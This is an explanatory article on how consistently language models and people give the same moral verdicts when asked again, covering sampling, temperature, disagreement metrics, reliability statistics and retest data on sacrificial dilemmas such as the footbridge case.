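# Consistency of language models' moral verdicts under repeated sampling, compared with human test–retest reliability

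## What it means to ask a person or a model the same moral question twice

Test–retest reliability measures how closely a respondent's answers on one occasion match their answers to the same items on a later occasion. Psychologists routinely report it for questionnaires, including moral ones. Researchers now run a similar check on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by sending a model the same moral question many times and counting how often its replies agree. The human and model figures look alike, but they may not mean the same thing, because what happens between the first answer and the second differs a good deal between a person and a model.

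The footbridge dilemma is a standard test item. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, word it roughly like this. A man standing on a footbridge next to a large man wearing a backpack sees an empty railroad car running out of control towards five people who cannot get off the track in time. If he pushes the large man onto the track, the car will stop and the large man will die. If he does not, the five will die. Should he push?

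Suppose a researcher asks a woman whether the man in the dilemma should push, and asks her again a week later. She says no the first time and yes the second. The researcher also asks a model twice, using a new conversation each time so that the second contains nothing from the first. The model also says no the first time and yes the second.

Comparing repeated answers requires a definition of "the same answer". Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants marked a point on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", while a model may reply with one word or four paragraphs. A verdict is the category a response falls into, such as "should not", regardless of its wording. A person who moves from 6 to 7 on the scale keeps the same verdict, and so does a model that argues from duty in one reply and from the value of life in the next, as long as both replies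 conclude against pushing. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, say that anyone who measures variation has to state which property of the text they are comparing. They add that assigning a text to a category is also uncertain, whether a human or another model does it.

### Why a person's answer changes

The woman may have changed her mind. Perhaps she thought about the bridge again, or argued about it with a friend, and came to a different view for a reason she could state. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, philosophers would mostly welcome this. Such a change should also last, so asking her a third time helps distinguish it from a temporary fluctuation.

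Her circumstances may have changed instead. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list passing emotions, pressure to conform, tiredness, drink and a smelly trash can next to the computer, though they cite conflicting evidence on several of these. Or she may have barely read the question. People often fill in online surveys while distracted, so Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, included questions about mind wandering and preoccupation in some of their surveys.

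Memory has the opposite effect and hides instability. A respondent who remembers last week's answer may simply repeat it, even though a fresh judgment might have come out differently. In *Simple Response Variance*, a 2004 lecture on errors in survey data, Biemer notes that this makes respondents look steadier than they are. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tried to prevent it by changing the characters' names between sessions. A longer wait also helps, but as Jenke and King observe, it gives more time for something relevant to happen to the respondent. They instead ask both questions within one survey, moments apart, with several similar questions in between.

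Indecision can also change a person's answer. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which a person gives a weight to each relevant feature, adds up the weights for each option and picks the option with the higher total. When the totals nearly match, a small influence can change her choice. She may even be indifferent, in which case she can pick one option this week and the other the next without any change in her underlying policy. Jenke and King discuss an older idea from survey research, that people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever one comes to mind at the time. In the footbridge case, for example, "five deaths are worse than one" competes with "one does not throw a man in front of a train".

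Researchers disagree about which of these causes is the main one. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey respondents have no real preference to report. Others think respondents' views are steady but the questions capture them badly. Jenke and King reject both as the main explanation and propose that people have an intrinsic randomness that would remain even with firm preferences and well-made questions.

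### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain the process for readers without technical training. The model starts with the dilemma and any instructions that the service adds. It processes all the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A procedure called the decoder uses these scores to choose one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

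Raw scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a formula named softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z<sub>i</sub> is the raw score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes all the numbers positive, and the division makes them add up to one.

Hydari and Iqbal give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose the tokens are "No", "Yes", "This" and "Pushing", and these are their scores for the first token of a reply to the footbridge question. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their total gives next-token probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

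Sampling divides the scores by the temperature before exponentiating them. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, so at 0.5 the probability of "No" rises to 0.869. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps, and at 2 the probability falls to 0.453. The ranking of the tokens by probability stays the same.

If the decoder samples, it lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. "No" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.637, "Yes" the stretch from there to 0.839, and the other tokens the rest. A random number generator supplies a number, and the decoder picks the token whose stretch contains it, so 0.41 gives "No" and 0.70 gives "Yes". The generator is a fixed algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long list of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same list, so if the model, prompt, software and numerical conditions also stay the same, the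 reply will be the same, token for token. Some commercial services let users set a seed, though they may promise repeatability only as a best effort.

Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, skips the random draw and always takes the most probable next token, which is "No" in the example. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, but the top token's probability approaches one as T approaches zero, and software usually takes the top token when the temperature is set to 0. Even then, rounding and server load can cause small differences between runs (numerical nondeterminism).

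A single token can change the rest of a reply. The model computes all later scores from text that includes it, so a reply that opens with "Yes" will tend to go on to defend pushing. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and in those models the token that determines the verdict may come hundreds of tokens before the verdict is stated.

### The verdict probability

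One number can describe the woman and the model alike. The verdict probability is the chance that a given respondent, person or model, returns a given verdict on a given item when someone asks afresh. For a model it follows from the token probabilities:

$$P(v) = \sum_{y\,:\,\mathrm{verdict}(y)=v}\;\prod_{n} p(y_n \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})$$

Here x is the dilemma, y is a complete reply and y<sub>n</sub> is its nth token. The product is the chance of one exact reply, and the sum adds up these chances for every reply that reaches verdict v. Suppose that in the toy example all replies that open with "No" conclude "should not", all that open with "Yes" conclude "should", and those that open with "This" or "Pushing" split evenly. The verdict probability of "should not" is then 0.637 plus half of 0.161, or about 0.72. Nobody can compute the full sum for a real model, because a vocabulary of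 50,000 tokens allows nearly 10<sup>94</sup> sequences of only twenty tokens. Researchers estimate it by asking the model the same question many times and counting the verdicts.

The idea of asking a person the same question repeatedly, without memory of earlier answers, predates language models. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, trace it to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, whose idea Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick took up in their 1968 textbook on mental testing. An interviewer asks Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, then "washes his brains" and asks again, many times. Mr. Brown is not certain how he feels, so his answers vary, and the share of favourable ones gives his probability of a favourable answer. Statisticians at the US Census Bureau proposed a similar model in 1964. As Biemer describes it, each person carries a coin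 with its own bias, which always lands the same way if the person never wavers, and each interview flips it once.

No interviewer can wash Mr. Brown's brains between questions, and people learn, get tired and grow used to being asked. Borsboom and colleagues argue that the thought experiment gives the word "probability" something to refer to in statistics, but is not evidence for any theory of the mind. A verdict probability of 0.72 for the woman on the footbridge question therefore summarises how her answers would vary across moods, lapses of attention and moments of wavering, without implying that there is a random generator in her head. A fresh conversation with a model comes very close to the procedure Lazarsfeld imagined for people, because the first exchange leaves no trace in the second.

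The verdict probability also distinguishes random variation from a change of view, which can produce the same pair of answers. If the woman had a 0.72 probability of answering "should not" on both Mondays, her answers differed by chance. If an argument with a friend lowered that probability from 0.95 to 0.10, they differed because her view had changed.

### Four ways of asking a model again

A researcher who reports asking a model again may have changed the seed or the temperature, repeated the question within one conversation, or asked a later version of the model. These methods are not interchangeable, though people often treat them as if they were.

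Asking a model the same question in a fresh conversation, with a new random seed and everything else unchanged, samples again from the same probabilities. This is Mr. Brown's procedure, and disagreements among the answers show how close the verdict was. Reusing the old seed adds no information, at least under matched conditions, because it reproduces the first answer.

Changing the temperature changes the probabilities themselves. Herbold and Lemmerich say that the choice of temperature effectively means using a different language model. This is a strong claim, since the trained parameters stay the same, but it is right about the statistics. A "no" at temperature 0.2 and a "yes" at temperature 1 are draws from two distributions, so their disagreement does not measure the spread of either. Changing the settings that cut off improbable tokens before the draw also changes the distribution.

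Repeating the question within the same conversation keeps the model and its settings the same but adds the first answer to the text the model processes, so the second answer depends directly on the first. The nearest human case is the woman who remembers last week's answer, and here too agreement may be mere repetition. The model may also change its answer, since people often repeat a question when the first answer did not satisfy them, and models learn from human conversation. A new chat window does not guarantee a fresh start either. Hydari and Iqbal point out that stored memory, retrieved documents and hidden instructions can all enter the text that reaches the model.

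A later version of a model has different parameters, and its verdict probabilities may have changed. Providers sometimes update a model without the user doing anything. Studies of people leave a gap, such as a week, so that participants can forget their first answer. A fresh conversation with a model doesn't include the first answer, so waiting a week has no benefit and adds the risk of testing a different version.

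### What rests on a single answer

People expect more consistency from moral verdicts than from tastes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong remark that nobody objects when a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but someone who calls capital punishment immoral today and acceptable tomorrow, with no new reason, can expect criticism. Philosophers use verdicts on particular cases as evidence for and against moral theories, and two incompatible verdicts on the same act cannot both be correct. Psychologists sometimes classify a participant as more or less utilitarian (judging acts by their total consequences) from an answer to a single dilemma. If the participant finds that dilemma hard to decide, the label depends on the day of the test.

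The same problem affects descriptions of a model's values. If someone sends the toy model the footbridge question once and reports the reply as its position, there is about a 28% chance that they will report "he should push," even though the model more often gives the opposite answer. Hydari and Iqbal advise that a single run is often insufficient evidence of how a system behaves if it samples its output.

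Developers of systems that allocate scarce medical resources or steer driverless cars also survey people about moral choices and train models on the answers. Boerstler and colleagues observe that these developers almost always ask each person only once. Their example is a doctor who prefers one day to spread resources equitably across hospitals and the next day to treat as many patients as possible. The model would be trained on whichever answer the doctor gave on the day of the survey. Leaving out the hard cases would not help much, because close calls provide the most information about where a person draws the line. Pooling many people's answers removes some of the noise, but that is little use for a decision aid meant to follow one doctor's values.

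## How consistency between two answers is measured

The toy model in the footbridge example answers "should not" with probability 0.72. If a researcher asks it twice, in separate conversations, the answers can differ in either order: "should not" and then "should", or "should" and then "should not". Each order has probability 0.72 × 0.28, so the chance that the two answers differ is about 40%. This chance is the two-answer disagreement, and for any two-way verdict with probability p it is

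$$D = 2p(1-p)$$

The formula also holds for a person if her verdict probability is the same on both occasions and her first answer does not influence her second. If the probability moves from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub>, the chance of differing answers becomes p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>). For the woman whose probability of "should not" fell from 0.95 to 0.10 after an argument with a friend, the chance is 86%. Random variation around a fixed probability never raises the chance of differing answers above 50% on a two-way question, so a rate well above 50% suggests that something changed between the two occasions.

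With more than two possible verdicts, the chance that two answers match is the sum of the squared verdict probabilities, and the disagreement is the remainder:

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Few studies report D directly. Most report a modal share, an entropy, a rate of unanimous runs or a correlation. The first three convert to D fairly easily. A correlation is a different kind of quantity, and it may be undefined for a single model.

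### Modal share and entropy

The modal share is the fraction of repeated answers that match the respondent's most frequent verdict. Boerstler and colleagues call it "response stability". In their study, a participant who picked the same kidney patient in 8 of 10 presentations would have a stability of 80%. With two patients to choose from, the lowest possible score is 50%. If p is the verdict probability, the modal share is max(p, 1 − p).

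One minus the modal share, p, is the share of answers that depart from the respondent's usual verdict. It understates how often people change their answers, because it is smaller than the rate at which two answers disagree, D. At p = 0.9, one answer in ten is unusual, but two answers differ 18% of the time, because the unusual one can come first or second. On a two-way question, the modal share equals (1 + √(1 − 2D))/2.

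Entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the available verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, use a normalised version:

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

K is the number of verdict categories, and p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in category k. A category with no answers adds zero to the entropy. Dividing the entropy by log K makes its maximum 1, which a model reaches only if it uses every category equally often.

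That division makes scores hard to compare between studies that use different numbers of categories. When p = 0.9, as before, the sum is 0.325 with natural logarithms. On a two-way question the divisor is log 2, or 0.693, and the normalised entropy is 0.47. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use five categories (the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is no verdict), so their divisor is log 5, or 1.609, and the same pattern of answers gives 0.20. A reader comparing the two scores would think one model less than half as variable as the other. Even a model that splits its answers evenly between two of the five categories scores only 0.43.

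The table gives the conversions for a respondent who uses only two verdicts.

| Modal share | Two-answer disagreement | Normalised entropy, two categories | Normalised entropy, five categories | Three answers not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.43 | 75% |
| 70% | 42% | 0.88 | 0.38 | 63% |
| 80% | 32% | 0.72 | 0.31 | 48% |
| 90% | 18% | 0.47 | 0.20 | 27% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.29 | 0.12 | 14% |
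| 99% | 2% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 3% |

When a respondent uses three or more verdicts, entropy no longer determines how often two answers differ. Suppose a model gives its main verdict 93.6% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other four categories. Its normalised entropy is also 0.20, but two of its answers differ only 12% of the time, rather than 18%, because entropy gives more weight to rare verdicts than D does.

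The number of categories also affects disagreement. If 60% of a model's answers blame the narrator, 30% blame everyone and 10% blame the other party, D is 54% over the full set of categories. If the researcher asks only whether the narrator is to blame, the first two verdicts merge, the split becomes 90 to 10, and D falls to 18%. Merging categories can lower disagreement but never raise it, so a comparison between people and models needs to use the same categories for both.

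Putting a mean modal share into the formula gives the correct average disagreement only if the modal share is the same on every dilemma. If it is 90% on every dilemma, the average disagreement is 18%. If it is 100% on eight dilemmas out of ten and 50% on the other two, the mean is still 90%, but the average disagreement is only 10%. For two-way verdicts with a mean modal share m, the average D lies between 1 − m and 2m(1 − m). The low end describes a respondent who always gives the same verdict on most dilemmas and is equally likely to give either verdict on the few others.

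### How many answers are needed

Some studies ask a model three times and report how often all three verdicts agree. Subtracting that rate from one gives the three-run disagreement, which is larger than D because a third answer adds chances to differ. When three verdicts split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the two-answer disagreement is two thirds of the three-run disagreement. If 9% of dilemmas split this way and the rest are unanimous, D is 6%. With two possible verdicts, the chance that three answers are not unanimous is 3p(1 − p), and two thirds of that is 2p(1 − p), the chance that two answers differ. When all three verdicts differ, every pair disagrees, so those dilemmas count in full. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva leave out these three-way splits when they determine a model's usual verdict, since no verdict has a majority.

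Three runs are a weak test of a model's consistency on any one dilemma. If a model returns a minority verdict 5% of the time, the chance that this verdict never appears in three runs is 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 86%, so the model will usually look fully consistent. With 15 runs, the chance is still 46%. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the minority verdict at least once.

After fifteen identical answers, the probability of a different verdict could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After three identical answers it could be as high as 63%, so such a small sample rules out very little.

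A threshold such as "nine out of ten" has similar limits, because passing it is decent evidence that a model isn't answering a question at random, but little more. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers were identical. They chose the cut-off to match a respondent who gives the same answer 99% of the time. Under their binomial formula, such a respondent almost always passes, but one who gives the same answer 90% of the time passes 74% of the time, and one at 80% still passes 38% of the time.

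Small samples also bias some of the measures. A respondent who is perfectly balanced between two verdicts has a true modal share of 50%, but one verdict usually comes out ahead by chance, so the average modal share is 75% in three draws and 62% in ten. Entropy is also biased toward making respondents look steadier than they are. With fifteen draws and five categories, a single stray answer raises it from zero to 0.15, with no possible values in between. Counting the pairs of answers that disagree avoids the bias. An eight-to-two split contains 45 pairs, of which 16 disagree, or 36%, whereas putting 0.8 into the formula would give 32%.

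Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how variable the model is, or as many as it takes to make the estimate as precise as the researcher needs. For a verdict probability near 0.9, about 35 runs give a 95% margin of error of ten percentage points, and about 140 give a margin of five.

A researcher needs many answers per dilemma to identify which dilemmas are close calls, but two per dilemma are enough to estimate the average disagreement if there are enough dilemmas. For example, if the true average is 10%, two answers on each of a thousand dilemmas give an estimate with a standard error of about one percentage point. Similarly, in studies of people, two sessions with several hundred participants can give a precise estimate of the group's average D, even though they reveal very little about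 any one participant's verdict probability.

Extra runs help only if the model generates a new answer each time. Lin warns that software between the researcher and the model may store a reply and return it when the same question is repeated, which would produce perfect agreement. Discarding answers can also inflate agreement. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) resubmitted a question up to four times if the model refused or gave an unusable reply, and kept the first valid answer. This suits their purpose of scoring questionnaires, but it would make a model that refuses half the time and answers "agree" the other half look almost perfectly consistent.

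A thousand replies from one model give a very good estimate of that model's verdict probability, but they still come from only one respondent. Lin describes the error of analysing repeated replies as if each came from a separate participant, which statisticians call pseudoreplication.

### Correlation, kappa and the intraclass correlation

Psychologists usually summarise repeated testing with a test–retest correlation. They plot each participant as a point, with the first session's score on one axis and the second's on the other, and calculate how closely the points follow a straight line. A value of 1 means that the first score predicts the second perfectly, and 0 means that it does not help at all. The correlation can be 1 even when answers change, for example if every participant moves up one point on a seven-point scale.

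Cohen's kappa is for categories. It compares the observed agreement, P<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement P<sub>e</sub> that would arise if the two sets of answers were unrelated but kept the same overall proportions:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa can differ even when participants change their verdicts equally often. Suppose that 91% of participants give the same verdict in both sessions. If half of the answers are "should" and half "should not", unrelated answers would agree 50% of the time, and kappa is 0.82. If 90% of the answers are "should not", unrelated answers would agree 82% of the time, and kappa is 0.50.

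The intraclass correlation, or ICC, does something similar with variances. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, give it as

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{people}}}{V_{\text{people}} + V_{\text{error}} + V_{\text{sessions}}}$$

V<sub>people</sub> is the variance between individuals, V<sub>error</sub> is the variance from individuals moving up or down unpredictably, and V<sub>sessions</sub> is the variance from the whole sample shifting between sessions. If the error variance is 1 and there is no shift between sessions, the ICC is 0.80 in a sample where the variance between people is 4, and 0.20 in a sample where it is 0.25. Participants are equally steady in both samples, but the ICC is lower in the second because they differ less from each other.

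Hedge and colleagues point out that psychologists use "reliable" in two senses that can conflict. An experimenter calls an effect reliable if nearly everyone shows it each time the experiment is run. Their example is the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. Someone who studies differences between people calls a test reliable if it ranks them in the same order each time. When everyone shows an effect to about the same degree, there are only small differences to rank them by. *Are we capturing individual differences?*, which examines tests of social cognition, concludes that reliability depends on the sample as well as the test, and that researchers should therefore measure it again in each study.

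A moral dilemma can have a very low test–retest correlation even when people's answers are very stable, if everyone favours the same verdict. Suppose every participant has a favoured verdict on the footbridge question and gives it 90% of the time. In one sample, half favour pushing and half oppose it. In another, everyone opposes it. A participant's two answers differ 18% of the time in both samples, but the test–retest correlation is 0.64 in the divided sample and 0 in the unanimous one.

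For two-way verdicts there is a way to convert. Let q be the overall share of "should not" answers, the same in both sessions, and r the correlation. Two answers taken from different, randomly chosen people would disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Two answers from the same person disagree less often, and r is the proportion by which the rate falls:

$$D = 2q(1-q)(1-r)$$

In the divided sample, q is 0.5 and r is 0.64, which gives 0.5 × 0.36, or 18%. In the unanimous sample, q is 0.9 and r is 0, which also gives 18%. Under these conditions kappa equals r and the ICC is nearly equal to it, so the formula works with any of the three. No similar formula works for ratings on a seven-point scale, because the correlation does not show how many participants were near the midpoint, where a small movement changes the verdict.

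### Why these correlations do not transfer to a single model

A single model is one respondent, so its first and second answers to a dilemma make only one point on the plot, which isn't enough to fit a line. In the ICC formula, the variance between respondents is zero. Collecting more answers from the model doesn't help. If it says "should not" 90% of the time, two of its answers agree 82% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is also 82%, so kappa is zero, as it would be if the model said "should not" 99% of the time.

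Researchers who publish such figures for models have used another source of variation. Shao and colleagues gave nine models 157 questionnaire items, five times in each of two languages, and reported ICCs and test–retest correlations for each model separately. Because each figure covers only one model, the variation has to come from differences between items. The questionnaires include items about caring for others, which the models generally endorsed, and items about enjoying cruelty, which they generally rejected. A model that does this on every run will have a high correlation even if its answers vary on all the difficult items in between.

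For example, if a model is equally likely to condemn or permit the act in each of ten dilemmas, its answers from one run to the next correlate at 0. Adding ten acts that it always condemns and ten that it always permits raises the correlation over all thirty to 0.67, even though two answers to any of the original ten still differ half the time.

Other researchers compare many models, treating each model as a person would be treated in a human study. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations between runs of at least 0.965 on every scale. The paper describes this as fundamentally different from human test–retest reliability, because memory, mood and context add noise to people's answers. The absence of that noise may well explain part of the high correlations, but the design also tends to raise them, since the 25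 models vary a lot and each scale combines several items.

Researchers can also create the variation with prompts. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) distinguishes studies that treat a model as one individual from studies that treat it as a population, for instance by telling it to answer as a series of different characters. Researchers can then compute statistics designed for groups of people, but the values depend on how much the characters they chose differ from one another.

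An ICC can be hard to interpret when it is applied to language models, as in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026). Kasat, Singh and colleagues sorted more than 600 replies from 13 models into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, and reported an ICC above 0.90 for every model across six dilemmas. They take this to mean that the models, unlike people, reason in nearly the same way whatever the dilemma. But if a model's replies belonged to the same stage on every dilemma, the variance between dilemmas would be close to zero, and an ICC with dilemmas in the place of people would be low. The average stages they report, which range only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas, support the claim more directly. Similar reasoning across six dilemmas also doesn't show that a model would repeat its verdict on any one of them.

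Some studies use one measure for people and another for models. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports test–retest correlations between 0.716 and 0.931 for its human participants, but for models it reports the variance of their scores over 100 runs. It concludes that people are much more stable. That could be true, but these figures can't establish it, because a variance is in squared scale points, while a correlation has no units and depends on how much the participants differ from one another.

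Two-answer disagreement avoids these difficulties because it needs only one respondent and one question. But it depends heavily on the choice of dilemmas. Questions with obvious answers, such as whether it is wrong to torture children for fun, can bring a respondent's average disagreement close to zero.

### Total scores and single verdicts

Many of the correlations that psychologists publish describe total scores over a whole questionnaire. Totals are steadier than the answers that go into them, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the difference. If one item has a test–retest correlation r, a total over n comparable items has the correlation

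$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With r = 0.30 and n = 10, the formula gives 3/3.7, or about 0.81. Reliability rises with more items because stable differences between people accumulate faster than noise. Suppose each item's variance is 1, of which 0.3 reflects a stable difference between people and 0.7 is noise. Summing ten items increases the stable variance a hundredfold, to 30, because the stable part is the same in every item. The noise partly cancels, so its variance grows only tenfold, to 7. The stable share of the total variance is then 30/37. This calculation assumes that all the items measure the same thing equally well and that a lapse on one item doesn't affect the next.

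If the items are two-way questions that divide the sample evenly, a single-item correlation of 0.30 means that people change their answer to any given item 35% of the time, even though many psychologists would accept a questionnaire whose total score had a correlation of 0.81. Comparing the 0.81 with a model's consistency on single dilemmas would therefore make people look far steadier than they are. Inverting the formula shows that if a total over n items has correlation R, the single-item correlation is R/(n − (n − 1)R), which the earlier conversion turns into D.

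A model's total score can also stay stable while its individual answers change. Pinhanez and colleagues ran a small open model, Llama-3-8B, ten times through a set of general-knowledge questions at temperature 1. The share of correct answers averaged 42.8% and varied by only about half a percentage point between runs. However, the model gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs on only 11% of the questions.

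## Sacrificial dilemmas answered again after a week or a month

Sacrificial dilemmas are cases like the footbridge, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave the same participants a series of these dilemmas in three online sessions, six to eight days apart. In a 2022 post about the study, they report a correlation of 0.66 between the ratings in the first two sessions. On average, 49% of participants changed their rating on the seven-point scale, and 14% switched to or from judging that the agent should act.

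The 49% includes people who changed their rating from 6 to 7 but kept the same verdict. The 14% is a better guide to how often verdicts change because it is much closer to a disagreement rate for questions with two possible answers.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren's (2020) master's thesis at Duke University, gives results for each dilemma. Its final sample was 241 people, nearly all British, who rated six dilemmas. The thesis and the later paper probably share most of their data, since the design is the same and the main figures differ by no more than a percentage point, so the thesis shouldn't count as a replication.

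| Dilemma and proposed act | Correlation, waves 1–2 | Any change of rating, waves 1–2 | Reversal, waves 1–2 | Reversal, waves 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas: divert poisonous gas from five workers to one | 0.58 | 56% | 20% | 16% |
| Shark: lure a shark away from five swimmers towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 17% | 17% |
| Expedition: cut one hostage's throat so that the others can escape | 0.64 | 55% | 17% | 15% |
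| Footbridge: push a man in front of a railroad car to save five | 0.74 | 44% | 11% | 7% |
| Baby: smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the group | 0.74 | 52% | 11% | 10% |
| Transplant: kill a patient and give his organs to five others | 0.66 | 28% | 6% | 6% |
| Average | 0.67 | 48% | 14% | 12% |

Rehren counts a reversal when a rating crosses the scale's midpoint, labelled "Neither". His analysis code leaves out moves to or from the midpoint, so a change from "should not" to "neither" does not count as a reversal. If "neither" counted as a third verdict, the disagreement would be higher than the table shows.

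Participants reversed their verdicts more than three times as often on Gas as on Transplant. This difference isn't visible in the correlations, since Transplant had by far the fewest reversals but an ordinary correlation of 0.66. Its correlation is probably no higher because nearly everyone opposes killing the patient, and a correlation depends on differences between participants.

If each participant's verdict probabilities stay fixed, an average disagreement of 14% puts the mean modal share between 86% and 92%. It is 92% if everyone is equally steady on every dilemma, and 86% if participants always give the same verdict in 72% of cases and are equally likely to give either verdict in the other 28%.

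### Dilemmas and moral questionnaires

To find out whether sacrificial dilemmas are unusually unstable, Rehren compared them with two questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how far people endorse five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven areas, including family, reciprocity and property. Half the items in each are short moral statements, such as "It's acceptable to steal food if you are starving", which respondents rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The retest data come from three earlier studies (Graham et al., 2011; Curry et al., 2019; Hatemi et al., 2019).

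| Questions | Participants | Gap | Lowest and highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sacrificial dilemmas | 241 | 6–8 days | 0.58–0.74 |
| Moral Foundations, Graham and colleagues | 123 | 37 days | 0.68–0.82 |
| Moral Foundations, Curry and colleagues | 137 | about a month | 0.46–0.75 |
| Moral Foundations, Hatemi and colleagues | 127 | 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 |
| Morality-as-Cooperation, Curry and colleagues | 137 | about a month | 0.66–0.87 |

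The ranges overlap so much that Rehren sees nothing unusual about the dilemmas. If anything, the comparison puts the dilemmas at a disadvantage, because the figures from Graham and from Curry describe ratings averaged over several statements, whereas each dilemma figure describes a single question. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a test–retest correlation of about 0.86 for an average over three dilemmas, if all three measured the same thing.

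Rehren calculated the figures for Hatemi's data himself, statement by statement, and also counted how many participants switched between agreeing and disagreeing. Between 13% and 20% switched over 2.5 years, depending on the moral concern, and between 10% and 15% switched over the following year. The questionnaire has no midpoint, so these counts include every change of side.

People reversed their answers to questionnaire statements over 2.5 years about as often as other people reversed their answers to dilemmas over a week. If most reversals came from lasting changes of view, which accumulate over time, the longer gap should have produced many more of them. The comparison is rough because the questions and samples differ, but it suggests that most of the disagreement is already present after a week.

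### Why totals and fitted scores look steadier

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, seem to contradict Rehren. They surveyed 122 adults twice and found that participants kept their relative standing on utilitarianism. In two further samples, of 130 and 327 people, each participant made 32 moral judgments across eight contexts known to affect how utilitarian people's answers are. Participants again kept roughly the same order. The researchers report near-perfect consistency when judgments were added together, and describe people's moral judgments as robustly consistent, at least on this dimension.

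Both findings can be true of the same people. If each dilemma has a retest correlation of 0.67, as in Rehren's data, and all of them measure one underlying tendency, a total over six dilemmas would have a retest correlation of 0.92, and a total over 32 would have one of 0.98. We should therefore expect the total to be almost perfectly consistent even if a participant reverses one verdict in seven. These correlations also measure only participants' relative standing, so a shift that everyone shares would not affect them.

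Psychologists who use the CNI model (for consequences, norms and inaction) ask about four types of dilemma. Acting does either more good than harm or more harm than good, and a moral norm either forbids the act or requires it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, defines three parameters that are fitted to the pattern of answers. C is the probability of judging by consequences, supporting action when it does more good than harm and inaction when it doesn't. N is the probability of following the norm, and I measures a general preference for doing nothing.

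In the model's equations, C equals how often a person supports acting when the benefits are greater minus how often she does so when they are smaller. Suppose a woman supports acting in 9 of 12 dilemmas with greater benefits and in 4 of 12 with smaller ones, so her C is 5/12, or about 0.42. A month later she answers the same dilemmas again and, within each group of 12, switches one answer towards acting and one away from it. Her C is still 0.42, although she has reversed four of her 24 verdicts, or 17%.

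A fitted score can still be less steady than a plain total over the same dilemmas because it depends on the difference between answers to two groups of dilemmas. A person who is generally reluctant to approve of drastic acts will be reluctant in both groups, so the subtraction cancels out this stable trait but not the noise.

*CAN Algorithm*, which proposes a different way of scoring the answers, reports that the model's developers considered even 24 dilemmas too few to give reliable scores for individual people. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of dilemma measures, notes that Körner and colleagues later enlarged the set to 48 to make it more suitable for studying individual differences. Doubling the number of dilemmas makes a person's overall score steadier but not their verdict on any single dilemma.

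### Explanations for the changes

Sacrificial dilemmas are hard by design, because they set a duty to save people against a duty not to kill. Rehren expected participants to waver on them more than on questionnaire statements, but they did not. This counts against the idea that dilemmas are a special case. Difficulty may still matter, because questionnaires also contain items that are hard to decide, and the gap between Gas and Transplant suggests that some dilemmas are much harder to decide than others.

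Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found no evidence that participants felt surer of their judgment the second time and settled on an answer they had only guessed at before.

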